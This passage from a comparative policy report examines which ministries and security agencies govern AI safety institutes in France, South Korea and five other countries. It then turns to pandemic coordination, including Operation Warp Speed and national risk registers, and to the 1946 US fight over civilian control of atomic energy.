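INESIA took a year to publish a detailed programme. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. Four support regulation, for example by giving testing tools to the 16 or more French regulators that will enforce the AI Act. Three concern systemic risks, including those from AI agents. The others organise open testing competitions and build shared data sets and software. LeMagIT notes that the most important projects have no public deadlines.

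The armed forces appear in only one of the eleven, a project called SEPIA, which ANSSI leads. The defence ministry's AI agency (AMIAD) is helping to develop cybersecurity tests for AI products. The team is cataloguing known attacks and designing trial break-ins for outside auditors to carry out. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that in August 2026 ANSSI, which was receiving many requests to assess AI systems, advertised for a contractor to give a second opinion on its approach.

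A defence secretariat therefore co-leads an institute that mostly does civilian work. The institute's greater difficulty is getting access to models. Its creation did not oblige any developer to submit one, and LeMagIT notes that outsiders usually have to rely on developers' own assessments of hacking and of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Evaluators need developers to share information such as model weights, and Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, thinks developers will take an interest only in evaluators who have good tests of their own (Alliancy, *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*, November 2026). Britain's institute, which already has such tests, gets cooperation in much the same way. Inria has started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

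President Macron has also pursued diplomacy, holding a remote meeting of governments and AI companies on November 9 that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Seven companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The companies agreed to disclose known risks and to prepare ways of interrupting their models, but the Élysée announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

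### Macron's defence council

Four weeks before that meeting, on October 14, Macron had treated AI more plainly as a security matter by devoting an entire defence council to it. The council is a closed meeting, prepared by the SGDSN, in which the president settles questions such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. The prime minister, the armed forces minister and the chief of the defence staff were due to attend. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* notes that AI is not on the legal list of the council's subjects, so the Élysée put it on the agenda under national security.

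This looks like the securitising move that Buzan and Wæver described, but Clubic reported no exceptional measures afterwards. The government still needs Parliament to impose security rules on companies, and the National Assembly had just taken the relevant bill off its agenda, one day before the debate. The bill would impose cybersecurity duties on about 15,000 organisations. ANSSI would check compliance, and the most critical organisations could face fines of up to €10 million or two per cent of worldwide sales. Committee members added software publishers to the bill, so the duties might extend to companies that develop AI tools. If the bill passes, ANSSI, which is part of the prime minister's defence secretariat, will supervise ordinary companies, a role that neither the NSA nor GCHQ has.

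France's armed forces have mostly worked on AI separately. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how the defence ministry set up AMIAD in 2024, planned to invest €2 billion in military AI by 2030, and signed agreements with Mistral for models and services, beginning with maritime surveillance. In June 2026 the armed forces minister declared military AI an essential security interest (Ministère des Armées, *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). The EU's treaties let governments set aside some market rules to protect such interests, so the declaration may make it easier to reserve contracts for French suppliers. The €2 billion is about 150 times the cost of Inria's programme, but it pays for AI that soldiers will use and gives the armed forces no say over what Mistral sells to others.

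### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry, rather than its intelligence service, leads AI policy, although North Korea has nuclear weapons and some of the world's most active state hackers. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The Act provides for national AI plans, a presidential council on AI strategy, a policy centre and an AI Safety Institute (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The safety institute had opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The Act gave it a basis in law, which Britain's institute does not have.

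The ministry also drafts the decrees that implement the Act. IAPP's *Global AI Governance South Korea* notes that these decrees contain many of the technical details of companies' duties, so the ministry decides much of what the law requires in practice.

In South Korea, companies that supply "high-impact" AI must manage its risks and make sure people can oversee it. CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes student assessment and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service among these high-impact uses. Separately, developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry. Korean and Chinese models probably fall below that threshold, which would leave mainly American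 companies subject to this duty. Some foreign companies must also appoint a local representative.

The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised at least a year without fines. In April 2025 the science minister reaffirmed that the government wanted as little regulation as possible, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (2025). *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (Jeon, 2025) found the same "minimum regulation" approach in the draft decree.

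IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece, calls the Act's regulatory parts largely symbolic. As evidence, it cites the renaming of the "National AI Committee" as the "National AI Strategy Committee". The new name is weak evidence, and the ministry can investigate companies, but later changes fit the criticism. The committee's restructuring took effect on the same day as the Act, according to Asia Business Daily. The revised decree of July 2026 gave AI products priority in public purchasing and supported start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

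### The Korean intelligence service

The AI Basic Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. A presidential decree defines which systems qualify for this exemption. The science ministry, a civilian body, drafts the decrees and so helps decide which of the security agencies' systems are exempt, though it seems unlikely to overrule the agencies about a secret system.

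The National Intelligence Service (NIS), which answers directly to the president, gets its role from other laws. South Korea divides responsibility for cybersecurity according to who owns the computers. The NIS is responsible for ministries and other public bodies, the defence ministry for the armed forces, and the science ministry and its internet agency for private companies. A public body that wants to install an AI system normally has to ask the NIS to review the system's security first.

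If a public housing agency buys a model to decide which applicants qualify for a subsidised flat, the science ministry's rules on high-impact AI apply because the model affects who gets a public service. The NIS checks whether the system could leak applicants' data or let an intruder into the agency's network. If the army then has the same company build a version for planning patrols, that version is probably outside the Act, but the company must still follow the Act for the housing agency's version.

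When the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025, the NIS could tell government bodies how to respond, but only a civilian regulator could act for the public. In February, the NIS accused the app of collecting too much personal data, including users' typing patterns, and told government bodies to take precautions. Several ministries blocked it on their computers. Everyone else could still download it until the civilian regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads on February 15. The app returned at the end of April after the company had changed its privacy terms.

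This division works less well when an attack hits both private companies and government. If an AI agent broke into a private payroll company and from there into a ministry, the science ministry would be responsible for the first breach and the NIS for the second. After a run of serious hacks in 2025, the president's National Security Office had to coordinate a joint plan. That office also has a say in AI strategy, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave one of its officials a seat on the presidential council. The NIS has not publicly disclosed any frontier-model testing of its own.

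### The other five

Japan's security agencies help oversee its AI Safety Institute but do not control it. The institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry. The defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat sit on the institute's oversight council, but civilian bodies outnumber them. Japan's 2025 AI law created a headquarters under the prime minister and set no fines. The law imposes so little that it hardly needs a national security exemption. At Macron's November meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi cited the institute's expertise and said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported.

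Canada put its AI safety institute in the innovation ministry in November 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Its signals-intelligence agency contributes through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which co-signed ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), an analysis of how attackers could exploit AI systems. Canada's AI bill, which lapsed in January 2025, would have exempted anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

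Australia's government announced its institute only in November 2025 and soon afterwards dropped a plan for compulsory safety rules. Its policy on the use of AI in government does not cover defence or the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to exchange staff and share information on frontier models, including how attackers might use them. The British AI minister and Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy signed the agreement, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Both held civilian posts, although hacking was the main worry and the two countries' signals-intelligence agencies have worked together for decades.

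India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies under the electronics and IT ministry. The ministry also oversees the national computer emergency response team, so it does not depend entirely on the intelligence agencies for advice about hacking. The defence ministry has had its own AI council since 2019. India's 2023 data protection law lets the government exempt security agencies.

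Israel is the hardest of the seven to classify. Its innovation and justice ministries wrote a policy in 2023 that left regulation to the existing authority in each sector. In 2025 the government set up a national AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, led by a reserve brigadier general. The National Cyber Directorate, which protects civilian networks, is in the same office. The defence ministry's research directorate is a member of the forum that plans national research infrastructure. The military probably has more influence than its formal role suggests, because so many people move between the army's technology units and Israeli companies.

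### Military threat, home developers and earlier responsibilities

Military threat, the most obvious explanation for giving security agencies a larger role, does not fit all of these countries. It fits Israel, but not South Korea, which is about as exposed, or India, which has two nuclear-armed rivals and fought a brief conflict with one of them in May 2025. France faces a less direct threat than South Korea or India, yet it gave a defence secretariat a formal share in its institute. The security agencies of threatened countries could already be so strong that they don't need a place in a civilian institute, which might well be true of South Korea. But if threat can explain both why security agencies join an institute and why they stay out, no arrangement could be evidence against that explanation.

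The presence of frontier developers cannot explain the differences either, because none of the seven countries has one by a strict definition. A looser definition would include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and LG and Upstage in South Korea. Even then, Canada's arrangement looks much more like that of Australia, which has no comparable company, than that of France. The lack of frontier developers may explain why all seven governments study models and negotiate for access but do not decide which models are released. It makes sense for such countries to share the work. France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have all joined Britain and others in testing whether AI agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes these tests and does not list India or Israel as participants.

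The best predictor of where a government put responsibility for AI risk is which ministry already ran digital policy. South Korea's science ministry was already in charge of telecommunications and the internet, and India's IT ministry had a similar role. In Canada, Australia and Japan, the ministry that promoted the technology industry got the institute. In France, the economy ministry handled digital business and the SGDSN handled cybersecurity, and the two now share responsibility. Allison's model would predict this pattern.

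This fit is partly to be expected, however, because most governments have several bodies with a claim to digital policy, and whichever one is chosen will nearly always have some earlier responsibility to point to. A proper test would be to predict which body is chosen. Canada and Australia also had cybersecurity agencies with a claim, but these belonged to intelligence services, and the institutes went elsewhere. France's cybersecurity agency did not belong to an intelligence service, and its parent body got half of the job. Perhaps a security body has a better chance when it does not spy and can publish most of its work. Japan is somewhat of a counterexample, because its national cybersecurity office also works for the prime minister rather than for an intelligence service, yet the economy ministry got the institute.

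Seven countries are too few to settle which explanation is right, because three yes-or-no explanations can combine in eight ways. France is the only EU member among the seven and the only one with a jointly led institute, so EU membership perfectly predicts joint leadership in this group but probably does little to explain it.

The governments also did not decide independently, since they were copying Britain and the United States and wanted to join the same international network. South Korea, France and India each set up an institute within about a year of hosting a global AI summit. The five civilian institutes may therefore be closer to one decision that spread than to five separate ones. The count also depends on how one classifies ANSSI. Anyone who regards it as a civilian cybersecurity authority could reasonably place France mostly in the civilian group, which would leave Israel as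 the only clear exception.

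## Pandemics and national risk assessment: health, interior and defence ministries

Governments were dividing responsibility for other catastrophic risks among ministries decades before frontier AI models existed. Health ministries usually lead on pandemics because they already do much of the work, such as tracking infections and approving medicines. Defence ministries contribute laboratories, aircraft and officials experienced in buying supplies quickly. COVID-19 tested this division of responsibility far more severely than any AI incident has, and auditors and public inquiries have since documented much of what happened.

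### The American split and the pandemic office

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) contains most of the American agencies that deal with epidemics. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs with little commercial market, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the companies may sell them. The Pentagon does its own research on infectious diseases, mainly to protect troops, and has an office that buys defences against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

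The president's staff are supposed to coordinate these agencies, and this has been the least stable part of the system. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged the National Security Council's global health unit into one that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. After COVID, Congress tried to create a more permanent arrangement through the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022, which required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy.

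The office opened in 2023 and took over from the White House teams on COVID and mpox, according to HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. Congress had created a civilian office, but President Biden chose a retired general, Paul Friedrichs, as its first director. Friedrichs, a doctor, had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on medicine and then worked at the National Security Council. His office coordinated the domestic responses to bird flu, mpox and Marburg virus, none of which was an attack.

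The White House pandemic policy office had more than 20 experts under Biden, according to *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, an August 2025 Think Global Health article by Nikki Romanik, one of the office's former leaders. The Trump administration inherited six of them, and all six had left by the end of June 2025. The National Security Council's separate biosecurity team was also empty after its head, Gerald Parker, resigned in July.

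A year later the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former deputy head of the FDA who had moved to HHS in May to advise the health secretary. She has questioned the value of COVID vaccines for children. According to The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person*, she was the office's only employee and worked with one director at the National Security Council, Rachel Idowu. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reports that the office has two staff, down from 15 in 2024, but it may be counting Idowu.

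CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported that the administration also made Brenner acting head of the FDA on November 30, 2026. That month KFF's appointments tracker, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, still listed her as director of the pandemic office. It is unclear whether she will do both jobs. If she does, the official who coordinates pandemic policy will also head the agency that approves vaccines.

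The civilian office's decline did not strengthen the security side, because the National Security Council's biosecurity team lost its staff the same summer. Krasner's point about presidents applies especially strongly here. Congress can require an office to exist, but it struggles to make a president staff it.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in the spring of 2020 as a joint programme of HHS and the Pentagon to develop, make and distribute COVID vaccines. Developing a vaccine often takes ten years or more. The programme saved time by paying some companies to build up production while they were still testing their vaccines, so that doses would be ready if the vaccines worked. The government lost its money if a vaccine failed.

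The two departments' secretaries chaired the programme together, but they divided the work.

Most of the money came from HHS, largely through BARDA. The vaccine contracts listed in *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (Siddalingaiah, 2021) add up to about $18 billion by March 2021. The largest were with Pfizer, for $5.97 billion, and Moderna, for $5.9 billion including development. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, later counted a combined total of at least $29.8 billion from the two departments by the end of September 2021 (*COVID-19*, 2022).

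The Pentagon handled most of the contracting. The Army's contracting command and the Pentagon's office for chemical, biological and nuclear defence arranged to obtain doses from all six companies in the programme. They used "other transaction agreements" with five of them, which are exempt from much of procurement law and let the two sides negotiate terms such as who owns the intellectual property. These agreements attract companies that don't normally want government work, but they also make spending harder to follow. GAO found that agencies had not publicly reported which companies received some of the awards.

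The Pentagon also led logistics. An Army general, Gustave Perna, was chief operating officer. Some military staff worked inside vaccine factories to resolve shortages, while others planned deliveries and protected the supply chain from foreign interference. The CDC worked with the military on the distribution plan, and private companies carried the doses.

The FDA decided whether to authorise Covid-19 vaccines. It could grant an emergency authorisation only if it found reasonable grounds to believe that a vaccine might be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweighed its risks. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later.

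The sharpest dispute was about vaccine approval. In the autumn of 2020 the FDA wanted companies to follow their trial volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose before applying, which made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. The White House held up the guidance. The FDA published the standard anyway in October, in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House gave way. The FDA won on the question that mattered most to it, in an election year, against a president who wanted the opposite. It had a legal power that nobody else could exercise, and the companies had good reason to want its approval to be credible.

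The Pentagon does not seem to have tried to influence that decision. It contributed speed, which HHS had trouble replacing. The two departments agreed that HHS would take over the whole programme by the end of 2021. HHS had the money and hundreds of scientists and officials who had worked on the programme. The Pentagon had assigned only 76 people, but some of them had skills that HHS lacked. In January 2022 GAO found that HHS had no strategy for filling staffing gaps in four of the seven areas of work it had assessed. HHS disagreed, saying it had finished its assessments and the transfer on time. Still, the Pentagon agreed to keep helping with purchases until at least September 2023.

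### Three ways to assess every risk together

Someone in government has to decide how much attention each risk deserves, including risks such as supervolcanoes that, unlike pandemics, have no obvious lead ministry. The United States, the United Kingdom and Finland have given this job to quite different bodies.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Department of Homeland Security, with its disaster agency | Cabinet Office | Security Committee, alongside the defence ministry |
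| Kind of body | Hybrid | Centre of government | Hybrid |
| Main document | Assessment of global catastrophic risk, every ten years | National Risk Register | Security Strategy for Society |
| Period considered | 30 years | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | No single period |
| Who acts on a risk | Whichever department already has the power | Lead department for each risk | Ministry responsible for the subject |

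The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The law defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, and it names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must assess these risks, consulting other departments, and plan how to keep civilians alive if a catastrophe occurs.

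The Department of Homeland Security guards borders and works against terrorism, but it also includes FEMA, which spends most of its time on hurricanes, floods and fires. Congress could have given the task to the Pentagon or the White House. FEMA was better suited to the second half of the task because it routinely feeds and shelters people after disasters.

The department gave the analysis to RAND, a research organisation that runs a policy centre for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues published their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline. They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of human activity, not asteroids or volcanoes. They treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse, for example by helping someone create a pathogen.

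The assessment is careful and unusually broad, but it gave the Department of Homeland Security no new authority over other agencies. The department cannot order the Pentagon to change its nuclear plans or HHS to buy more vaccine. In March 2025 Trump ordered his national security adviser to coordinate a separate national risk register, covering natural and malign risks to infrastructure. That would bring the American arrangement closer to the British one by putting the president's staff in charge.

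The UK Cabinet Office publishes the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to severe space weather. For each one, officials in a lead department describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and experts challenge it. The officials then score its likelihood and impact from one to five, and the Cabinet Office puts the scores on a single chart.

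The chart lets a minister compare a pandemic with a cyberattack, which separate ministries can't easily do. It is less useful for the very worst risks, because its scale for deaths reaches the top level at about 1,000. An event that kills 1,000 people, the register's pandemic scenario with as many as 840,000 deaths, and a risk that might kill nearly everyone would all get the same score. The five-year period also leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI, which the government has analysed separately as a long-term, "chronic" risk.

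Lead departments can also prepare for the wrong threat. The public inquiry into COVID found in 2024 that Britain, where the health ministry was the lead department, had relied too heavily on planning for an influenza pandemic. The inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead on emergencies that affect the whole system, and the government has since promised it a greater role, according to the July progress report *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

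The UK government says one aim of its 2023 strategy was to "formalise central leadership". The strategy sets 15 goals for 2030. The Cabinet Office leads on four, including exercises and a "Biothreats Radar" that combines data on outbreaks in people, animals and plants for 14 departments and agencies. The UK Health Security Agency leads on three and shares a fourth with the health ministry. The defence ministry leads on one, microbial forensics (working out where a pathogen came from and whether someone engineered it). Senior officials from the departments meet every quarter, and the departments report progress to the centre twice a year.

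In the spring of 2026, for example, passengers on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic caught Andes hantavirus. The Health Security Agency led the British response, with support from the foreign ministry, the health service and the armed forces. Its work included contact tracing and a mobile laboratory on Saint Helena. The agency remained in charge even when the response needed the armed forces to parachute medics and supplies onto the island of Tristan da Cunha, which has no airport.

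Finland's Security Committee, which took its present form in 2013, works alongside the defence ministry. The ministry hosts its secretariat, and the ministry's most senior civil servant chairs it. But the most senior civil servants from the other ministries also take part, as do agencies such as the police, the border guard and the organisation that manages emergency stockpiles. The committee prepares the Security Strategy for Society, which lists the functions the country has to keep going in any crisis, including leadership, the economy, health services and people's psychological resilience.

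The strategy is organised around what society needs rather than around specific threats. A hospital needs electricity whether an ice storm or a saboteur has cut the line, so the ministry responsible for energy has to plan for both. The interior ministry coordinates a separate national risk assessment. The committee doesn't take command in a crisis; during COVID, the health ministry and the prime minister's office ran the response.

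The Finnish committee is probably as civilian in practice as the British one, although it looks like the most military of the three arrangements on paper. Finland has conscription and a long border with Russia, so a committee based at the defence ministry may seem less strange to its health officials than it would elsewhere. The country is also small enough for the committee's members to know each other. These circumstances make it hard to tell whether the arrangement would work as well in a larger country.

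### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On October 24, 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab belongs to neither a health ministry nor a security agency. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government will give it £100 million, in the same package as an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds that another £65 million will go to disease monitoring and countermeasures against priority pathogens.

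The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's own explanation. Its own management will therefore legally run it, and the government wants it to have enough autonomy to operate like an AI company. It will have a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The announcement named no director or committee members, so it is not yet publicly known who will run the lab. Its official partners are the Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl, the only one of the three that belongs to the defence ministry.

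Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a pattern in which the government creates institutions outside its departments to deal with different aspects of AI. This is attractive after a summer in which the prime minister abolished the science ministry, because a reorganisation would disturb a non-profit less than a department. A non-profit can also pay more than the civil service, but it would be further from the ministers who have to act on its findings.

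The companies may matter more than any of the ministries. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. At face value this is twice the government's contribution, although credits presumably cost the companies less than cash would. The lab would therefore depend on American developers for its main tool. In September the White House had asked the same two developers to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute, and a similar request during an outbreak would be much more serious. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has made a weaker promise, offering research collaboration and saying it will "look to provide" access to its models.

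### Whether security agencies neglect natural and accidental risks

Security agencies spend most of their time on people who mean harm, but natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents involve no hostile intent. One might therefore expect these agencies to prepare for attacks such as anthrax letters and neglect influenza.

There is some evidence that security agencies focus more on deliberate attacks than on natural outbreaks. Bolton's 2018 merger put global health in a unit that otherwise worked on weapons. American purchases before COVID also leaned heavily towards attacks. A 2021 New York Times investigation found that the national stockpile had spent nearly half its budget on anthrax vaccine for much of the previous decade, and it entered the pandemic short of masks. But the health department, HHS, ran the stockpile, not the Pentagon. The 2001 anthrax attacks had made bioterrorism a security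 issue in the sense used in securitisation theory, and HHS spent its money accordingly. The bias came from the accepted definition of the risk, and moving the stockpile to a different civilian agency would not have removed it.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. The Pentagon assigned generals and contracting officers to the COVID response even though nobody had shown that the virus was an attack. Friedrichs, who had a military background, spent most of his time as director on natural outbreaks. Finland had kept emergency stockpiles since the Cold War in case of war or blockade, and in 2020 it used them to supply hospitals with masks, which many richer countries were struggling to buy. Much of the equipment is useful against both attacks and natural outbreaks. For example, a test that detects an unfamiliar virus in a patient's lungs works the same way regardless of how the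 virus got there.

British spending does not show a strong preference for hostile threats either. Of the £1.83 billion the UK government has announced for a network of biosecurity centres, £1 billion is for the animal and plant health laboratories at Weybridge. Dstl gets £580 million for a new laboratory at Porton Down, and £250 million goes to a third centre, apparently the Health Security Agency's. The defence share, just under a third, is large compared with the one goal in 15 that the defence ministry leads, though secure laboratories are expensive and the Weybridge laboratories protect farms as well as people. Some work under the strategy is secret, so the defence share could be higher.

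Civilian bodies also neglect pandemic risks. Britain's health ministry planned for the wrong pandemic, and a White House with little interest in the subject let both its pandemic office and its biosecurity team lose all their staff.

The worry seems best founded for accidents. The British strategy names accidental release as one of three kinds of threat, alongside natural and deliberate ones, and warns that it is growing as more laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. Yet only one of the 15 goals mentions it by name, and that goal concerns the international response afterwards. One innocent explanation is that a workplace safety regulator already inspects British laboratories. But a defence ministry may cause accidents itself. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years sent out live anthrax in samples it believed were dead. An agency that runs such laboratories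 has reason to understand the danger but less reason to want outside inspections. The American NSA is in a similar position with software flaws.

Security agencies seem to work hard on natural disasters once a leader tells them to. Any distortion in their priorities shows between disasters, when officials decide what to buy and which scenarios to rehearse. A register that puts all the risks on one chart helps with this, even if its top category is too broad, because an official who wants more anthrax vaccine has to explain why it should come before masks.

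### The five signs in pandemics and risk assessment

Civilians and offices at the centre of government write most of these documents. The Cabinet Office writes the British risk register and coordinates the biological security strategy. Congress wrote the American laws, and outside researchers wrote the assessment that one of those laws required. In Finland, a defence official chairs the committee that drafts the strategy, but every ministry contributes to it.

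Civilian agencies have far more legal power than defence agencies in a pandemic. The Pentagon could buy 100 million doses of a vaccine, but it needed the FDA to authorize giving them to the public. The FDA used that power against the president's wishes. No American body that tests frontier AI models has comparable power over them.

During Operation Warp Speed, HHS had most of the money and the Pentagon had the contracting officers and logisticians. Neither could have run the programme alone at that pace. The White House pandemic office has had very little money or skilled staff since 2025.

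Secret information matters less in a natural outbreak than in AI or cyber security, because the essential facts come from hospitals, farms and sewage. It matters more when someone has used a biological weapon. In 2026, after analysing samples from the body of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Britain and four other countries announced that Russia had poisoned him with epibatidine, a lethal toxin. A health ministry could not easily have built that case alone.

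The prevailing definition of biological risk has changed with events. Anthrax letters shifted its focus to terrorism in the 2000s, and COVID shifted it back to natural disease, at least in Britain, where the 2026 report lists natural threats first. AI may be returning the focus to terrorism, since the same report warns that easier access to skills and knowledge will help hostile actors as well as scientists.

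## Two earlier contests: atomic energy and cryptography

Congress has twice put a civilian body in charge of a field the military wanted to control. In 1946 it gave atomic energy to a civilian commission, and in 1987 it gave the standards agency now called NIST responsibility for the security of most government computers. Both times the military recovered much of its influence within about ten years, although Congress left the main provisions in place.

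### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and its commander, General Leslie Groves, still controlled the laboratories and factories when the war ended. The first bill to replace this arrangement, sponsored by Andrew May and Edwin Johnson and known as the May-Johnson bill, came before Congress in October 1945. The Army helped draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have created a part-time commission with sweeping powers and let serving military officers sit on it.

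Groves testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilians who had organised much of America's wartime research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, leading physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings, but many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites objected. They expected it to keep their research under military control and heavy secrecy. Opponents called it a "military" bill, which Alex Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) notes was not entirely true. Nothing in it required the commissioners to be officers. But the criticism led President Truman, who had urged Congress to pass the bill quickly, to withdraw his support.

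Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill on December 20. Atomic Archive reports that Groves opposed it because he thought it had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. He also objected to civilian custody of the weapons, and he wanted the commissioners to be part-time because he expected more eminent people to accept such posts.

McMahon had first proposed excluding the military from the commission's work. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. The House of Representatives went further and voted to put a military representative on the commission itself, but it gave way in the final negotiations, Time reported that summer, so the armed forces got only a liaison committee.

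Truman signed the result, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on August 1. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five members who could hold no other job. The compromise with the armed forces worked as follows:

1. The War and Navy Departments chose the members of the Military Liaison Committee.
2. The AEC had to consult the committee on everything that the committee itself considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs.
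3. If the committee thought that the AEC was harming the armed forces' responsibilities, it could complain to the secretaries of the two departments.
4. Either secretary could take the complaint to the president, whose decision was final.

So the AEC had the legal power, but the officers decided which of its business concerned them and had a guaranteed route to the president. The Act also reserved the post of director of military applications for a member of the armed forces. It wrote the military's definition of the risk into civilian law from the beginning. It ranked the "common defense and security" above all other aims of atomic policy, including public welfare and scientific progress, and allowed the death penalty for some betrayals of atomic secrets.

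### How the weapons moved to the armed forces

The AEC began with custody of the whole stockpile, which in 1947 was nuclear material for 13 bombs, none ready to drop. Its officials argued that the weapons were too complicated and dangerous for soldiers to maintain. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, also wanted to keep custody because he thought the military was far too eager to use the bombs, according to Wellerstein. He resisted every transfer to the military, believing that the patterns of an agency's first years would determine its later powers.

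The AEC lost custody through many small decisions. In June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training. In April 1951 he authorised the transfer of a few complete weapons, for use from Guam, without consulting the AEC first. In 1953 President Eisenhower released cores to match the military's assemblies. By 1955 he had agreed to regular overseas deployments, but at first he left the most powerful hydrogen bombs with the AEC.

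A chronology attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a 1961 White House paper, shows how weak civilian custody of nuclear weapons had become. In 1956 the AEC still nominally held some of the weapons at military bases, but it agreed to let military personnel act as its custodians there. That spring it also gave up any concerted effort to defend the principle of civilian control. By the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, the stockpile had grown from about 1,000 weapons to about 18,000, and the armed forces held roughly 90 per cent.

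Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the change. The Cold War made it seem more urgent to have bombs ready for use. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, partly because some of them trusted the military more. The bombs also became easier for soldiers to handle, and newer designs had sealed cores that could not be stored in a separate building.

The third reason makes it harder to claim simply that the side with the experts wins. The AEC owned the laboratories that designed the bombs, and when those laboratories made the weapons simpler, they removed the AEC's best technical argument for keeping custody of them. Wellerstein warns against overstating the role of the technology, since the designers could have kept the cores separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

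Officers who held nuclear weapons still needed the president's authority to use them, although Eisenhower gave some commanders that authority in advance for certain emergencies. Presidents approved the main transfers, in one case without asking the civilian agency. Krasner's view that presidents decide which agencies matter explains this at least as well as the idea of a military takeover does.

### Separating the regulator from the promoter

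After a 1954 law let private companies own nuclear reactors, the AEC faced a different conflict, because it had to both encourage the new industry and license it. Critics in the 1960s said it was too lenient on radiation limits, reactor safety and the choice of sites. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs.

On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to an official history (Wellock and Boyle 2025). Nearly 2,000 regulatory staff went to the new commission and more than 6,300 people to the research agency. The research agency also got the weapons laboratories, so a civilian department still designs and builds American warheads, while the Pentagon holds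 and deploys them.

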